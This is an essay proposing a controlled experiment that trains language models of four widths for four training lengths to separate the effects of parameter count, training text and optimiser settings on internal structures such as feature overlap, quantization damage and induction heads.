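No published study appears to have trained language models of several widths on both small and very large amounts of fresh text, finished the learning-rate decay each time, and measured the models' internal structures. Existing studies usually change two things at once, such as the amount of text and the learning rate. A research group with a modest computing cluster could run an experiment that varies them separately.

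### Four widths and four training lengths

The researchers could build four 16-layer models with widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so doubling the width quadruples the number of non-embedding parameters. They would train each model on 20, 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter.

| Width | Parameters | Tokens at 20 | Tokens at 100 | Tokens at 500 | Tokens at 2,000 |
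|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12.6 million | 0.25 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.3 billion | 25 billion |
| 512 | 50 million | 1.0 billion | 5.0 billion | 25 billion | 101 billion |
| 1,024 | 201 million | 4.0 billion | 20 billion | 101 billion | 403 billion |
| 2,048 | 805 million | 16 billion | 81 billion | 403 billion | 1.6 trillion |

Each row shows the effect of more text at a fixed model size. Neighbouring models share some token counts, so the grid also allows comparisons between model sizes trained on the same amount of text. For example, the longest run at width 512 and the run at width 1,024 with 500 tokens per parameter both use 101 billion tokens. With μP and the correction to its weight decay, features should change at similar rates in both runs.

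By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the smallest run takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations and the largest about 7.8 × 10²¹, roughly 400,000 times as many. The largest needs only 1.3 per cent of the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla. These figures leave out the output layer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would add about 65 per cent to the compute for the smallest run and 8 per cent for the largest.

All four models have the same depth, so the wider ones also have more parameters. Adding a network with 64 layers and a width of 512 would separate width from parameter count, because it has 201 million parameters, the same as the one with 16 layers and a width of 1,024. If features overlap because the network has too few dimensions, the deep, narrow network should have more overlap. Comparing the two networks' losses would not be enough. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes two models trained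 on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048 and the other with 256 layers and a width of 1,024. The wider one had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on benchmarks.

The researchers should repeat every run with at least three random seeds. Seeds barely affect the loss, but they can change which features share a neuron. Other structures seem more stable. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows that attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar checkpoints in every seed of Pythia's 14-million-parameter model. Running ten seeds for the two narrowest models would add less than 1 per cent to the total compute.

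### Finishing the learning-rate decay

Every model in a comparison should finish its learning-rate decay. Otherwise an effect of the high learning rate could be mistaken for an effect of less text, as it was in the studies of quantization damage. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compared models made by cooldowns from a constant-rate run with models trained on cosine schedules. In a 210-million-parameter model, a cooldown over the last 20 per cent of the steps matched the best cosine schedule almost exactly. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had an average benchmark score of 46.20 with the cooldown and 46.26 with the cosine.

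Hägele and colleagues needed about half the usual compute in their scaling experiment, with runs at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. The saving would be smaller here because the longest run uses most of the compute. Separate runs would need 20 + 100 + 500 + 2,000 = 2,620 tokens per parameter. A single long run with three extra cooldowns would need 2,000 + 4 + 20 + 100 = 2,124, which is 19 per cent less.

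If each cooldown takes up 20 per cent of its run, the cooldown in the longest run lasts 100 times as long as the one in the shortest. Quantization damage depends heavily on the decay, so to measure it the researchers should add cooldowns of equal length. The runs at 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens per parameter could each have one that lasts 20 tokens per parameter. That would be only 1 per cent of the longest run. Hägele and colleagues nearly matched the cosine schedule with a 5 per cent cooldown, but they didn't show that 1 per cent is enough.

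### Weight decay and batch size

The best optimiser settings depend on the amount of text, so using the same settings for every run would favour some training lengths over others. AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The finished weights are therefore roughly an average over the last 1/(ηλ) updates. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express this span as a share of the whole run:

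τ = B / (ηλD)

B is the number of tokens in a batch and D is the number of training tokens. In runs at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter (D/N), the best τ fell roughly as 1/√(D/N). Going from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter should therefore cut the best τ to a tenth. If η and B stay the same, the best weight decay also falls to a tenth. The best batch size grows as a power of D and doesn't depend on model size.

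A poor hyperparameter choice may barely affect the loss. When Bergsma and colleagues tuned the weight decay for a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, the loss fell only from 2.810 to 2.805. Yet weight decay determined how many features Liu and colleagues' toy networks kept, and weight decay and batch size affected effective rank in Kulkarni and colleagues' models.

Tuning makes the long runs differ from the short ones in their settings as well as their text. The researchers can address this by training two versions of each shorter run. One is a cooldown from the long run and keeps its settings, and the other is a separate run with settings tuned to its own length. Both models have the same size, text and number of tokens, so any consistent difference between them comes from the training procedure.

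Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for the loss. In seven cases, models made by cooldowns matched separately tuned runs to within 0.0012. But their run lengths differed by a factor of just over two, whereas the run lengths here differ by a factor of up to 100.

With both versions of the shorter runs and three seeds, the experiment would take about 3.4 × 10²² operations. Sixty-four chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about 15 days. Doing the widest model's longest run only once would cut the computation by nearly half.

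### The same text in every run

If the longer runs contained more code or mathematics than the shorter ones, the effect of that change in mixture could be mistaken for an effect of training length. Huang and colleagues avoided this by sorting their documents into 224 groups by source and topic, shuffling each group, and merging the groups by drawing from each at a constant rate. Any starting portion of at least 1 billion tokens had almost the same mixture as the whole. The shortest run in the grid has only 250 million tokens, so the researchers would have to check its mixture separately.

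The data mixture also affects what a given loss means. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pretraining data shifted the relation between a model's losses on different texts, while switching from Llama to Mamba, a very different architecture, had little effect.

The training text should also contain no repeats. Chai and Xiong found that repetition harms larger models more, so a researcher who reused a fixed collection could mistake that harm for an effect of size. The longest run needs 1.6 trillion distinct tokens, fewer than the 4 to 6 trillion that OLMo 2's developers used.

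To measure stored bits, the researchers could scatter newly worded biographies of invented people through the text. They might use 1,000 people who each appear once per 10 million tokens, another 1,000 once per 100 million and another 1,000 once per billion. At about 80 tokens each, the biographies would make up less than 1 per cent of the text.

Scaled to the four model sizes, Gu and colleagues' threshold is about one mention per 14 million, 70 million, 340 million and 1.7 billion tokens. If capacity is the limit, the two narrowest models should learn only the most common group, the third should learn two groups, and the widest should learn all three, however long they train. In its longest run, the model of width 512 would train on about 1,000 mentions of each person in the middle group. If it learned them, too few exposures would better explain its earlier failure.

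### Comparing models at equal loss

A wider model usually learns more from the same text, so a narrow one might develop the same structure, but later in training. Researchers can help test this by comparing a small model trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly to the same loss.

Two of Huang and colleagues' runs make such a pair. Their model with 85 million non-embedding parameters had a loss of 2.4685 after 8.5 billion tokens, and their 206-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.4691 after 2.6 billion. The two also did about equally well on a large set of tasks, with average losses of 0.907 and 0.910 bits per byte on the correct answers.

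If a structure is the same in both models of such a pair, it probably depends on how much a model has learned. Limited capacity becomes a more plausible explanation if the structure is stronger in the small model, and too little training text becomes more plausible if it is stronger in the large one. Neither result would be conclusive, because the models differ in both size and training length. The grid's other comparisons change only one of these at a time, so they would show which difference matters.

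Comparing pairs of models at equal loss requires extra cooldowns. Under Huang and colleagues' scaling law, the model of width 512 would reach a loss of about 2.45 after 2,000 tokens per parameter on text like theirs, and the model of width 1,024 would reach the same loss after about 16. The loss of 2.45 is an extrapolation, so the researchers would have to adjust the larger model's token count after measuring the smaller model's actual loss.

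*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) made an early comparison of this kind, using checkpoints of six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per parameter for the smallest and 1.7 for the largest. At the same loss, models of different sizes made similar predictions for individual tokens. Loss also predicted accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, regardless of model size.

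There were exceptions. Xia and colleagues generated text that had a high probability under the 125-million-parameter model and a low probability under the 30-billion-parameter model. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. All the models got better at predicting such text early in training. The larger ones later assigned it lower probabilities, but the smallest never did.

More recent evidence also supports using loss as a guide to ability. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) plotted benchmark results against loss for models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data. The results fell on a single curve. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, especially when the loss was close to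 its minimum. Models also kept improving on those tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

All of these studies compared predictions or test scores. Two models could make the same predictions with different internal structures, so the experiment would have to measure those structures directly. Xia and colleagues also used checkpoints from partway through training, before the learning rate had finished decaying.

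### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the change each explanation predicts as a model of fixed size is trained from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter. The last column marks the rows where two explanations predict the same change and lists a training run that would separate them.

| Measurement | Too few parameters | Too little text | Training procedure | Same prediction, and the run that separates them |
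|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap among rare features | Persists or grows | Falls | Persists | Parameters and procedure: same size and text, different weight decay |
| Bits stored about rare invented people | Level off | Keep rising | Level off | Parameters and procedure: same size and text, different settings |
| Quantization damage after equal cooldowns | Rises | Rises | Little change | Parameters and text: wider model, same text |
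| Effective rank of the output layer | Falls late in training | Rises | Rises if batches grow | Text and procedure: cooldown from the long run, same batch size |
| Share of layers that can be removed | Falls | Falls | Little change | Parameters and text: wider model, same text |
| Copying by induction heads | Weakens late in training | Appears, then persists | Little change | None |

The explanations are hardest to separate for quantization damage and removable layers. A model trained on little text may tolerate quantization or the loss of a layer because it hasn't learned much yet, and more text would then make it more fragile even if it had plenty of spare capacity. If fragility grows because the model is running out of capacity, it should start growing later in a wider model trained on the same text. If fragility depends only on how much a model has learned, the two models should be equally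 fragile at equal loss.

Comparing models at equal tokens per parameter can be misleading because some attention heads emerge after similar numbers of tokens across model sizes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found this pattern for several kinds of specialised head in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their result is in line with earlier findings that induction heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens.

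At 20 tokens per parameter, the narrowest model in the grid has trained on only 0.25 billion tokens, while the widest has trained on 16 billion. The widest would probably have induction heads and the narrowest would not, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of capacity. Both should have them after 16 billion tokens. The narrowest model would reach 16 billion well before the end of its longest run, so this check needs only one more cooldown.

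### What researchers can test with public models

Kricheli and colleagues have released all the checkpoints of their roughly 1,900 small models. These are useful for studying badly undertrained networks and for trying out measurements, but they can't replace the long runs. Most of the models were trained on between 1 and 7 tokens per parameter, for up to three passes over the text. Their vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, so a model with 5 million parameters can be at most 50 dimensions wide, even if all its parameters are in the embedding table.

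The additional Pythia seeds from *PolyPythias* show how much a measurement varies between runs, but each Pythia size was trained to completion at only one length. Researchers could run short cooldowns from earlier checkpoints, although the later checkpoints would start from a lower learning rate.

SmolLM3 is better suited to this experiment because it has a long phase at a constant learning rate. Researchers could start cooldowns from its public checkpoints at several points, using the same text each time. A cooldown of 75 billion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Comparing the results would show the effect of longer training in a 3-billion-parameter model, but separating all three explanations would also require a wider model trained in the same way.

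OLMo checkpoints also cover long training runs. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from three stages of OLMo 3's training, including the first step. Comparing checkpoints across stages would mix the effect of training length with the effects of changes in the text or schedule. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that developers rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training, and that those for the small SmolLM2 models start comparatively late, so they may miss early changes.

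### Limits of the experiment

The widest model has 805 million parameters, far fewer than most models in use. A structure that disappears with longer training at this size could persist in a much larger model that has more to learn. In the narrowest model, the embedding tables hold 16.4 million parameters and the layers hold 12.6 million. Much of the information about the invented people could be stored in those tables, so the researchers should also report stored bits per total parameter.

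Some of the measuring tools also have to be trained. In dictionary learning, for example, a poorly trained dictionary could miss rare features that the language model represents. The researchers would have to train every model's dictionary for the same amount of time, then train some for longer to see whether the number of features it finds changes. Similarly, fine-tuning a model for longer after removing layers makes more layers look unnecessary.

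Even the longest runs would stop before the models had learned all they could. Huang and colleagues' law suggests that after 2,000 tokens per parameter, the width-1,024 model's loss would still be about 0.04 higher than it would be with unlimited text, compared with 0.30 higher after 20 tokens per parameter. The average loss could therefore fall only a little further, but much of that improvement could come from rare facts and phrases, where the case for blaming a shortage of text is strongest.
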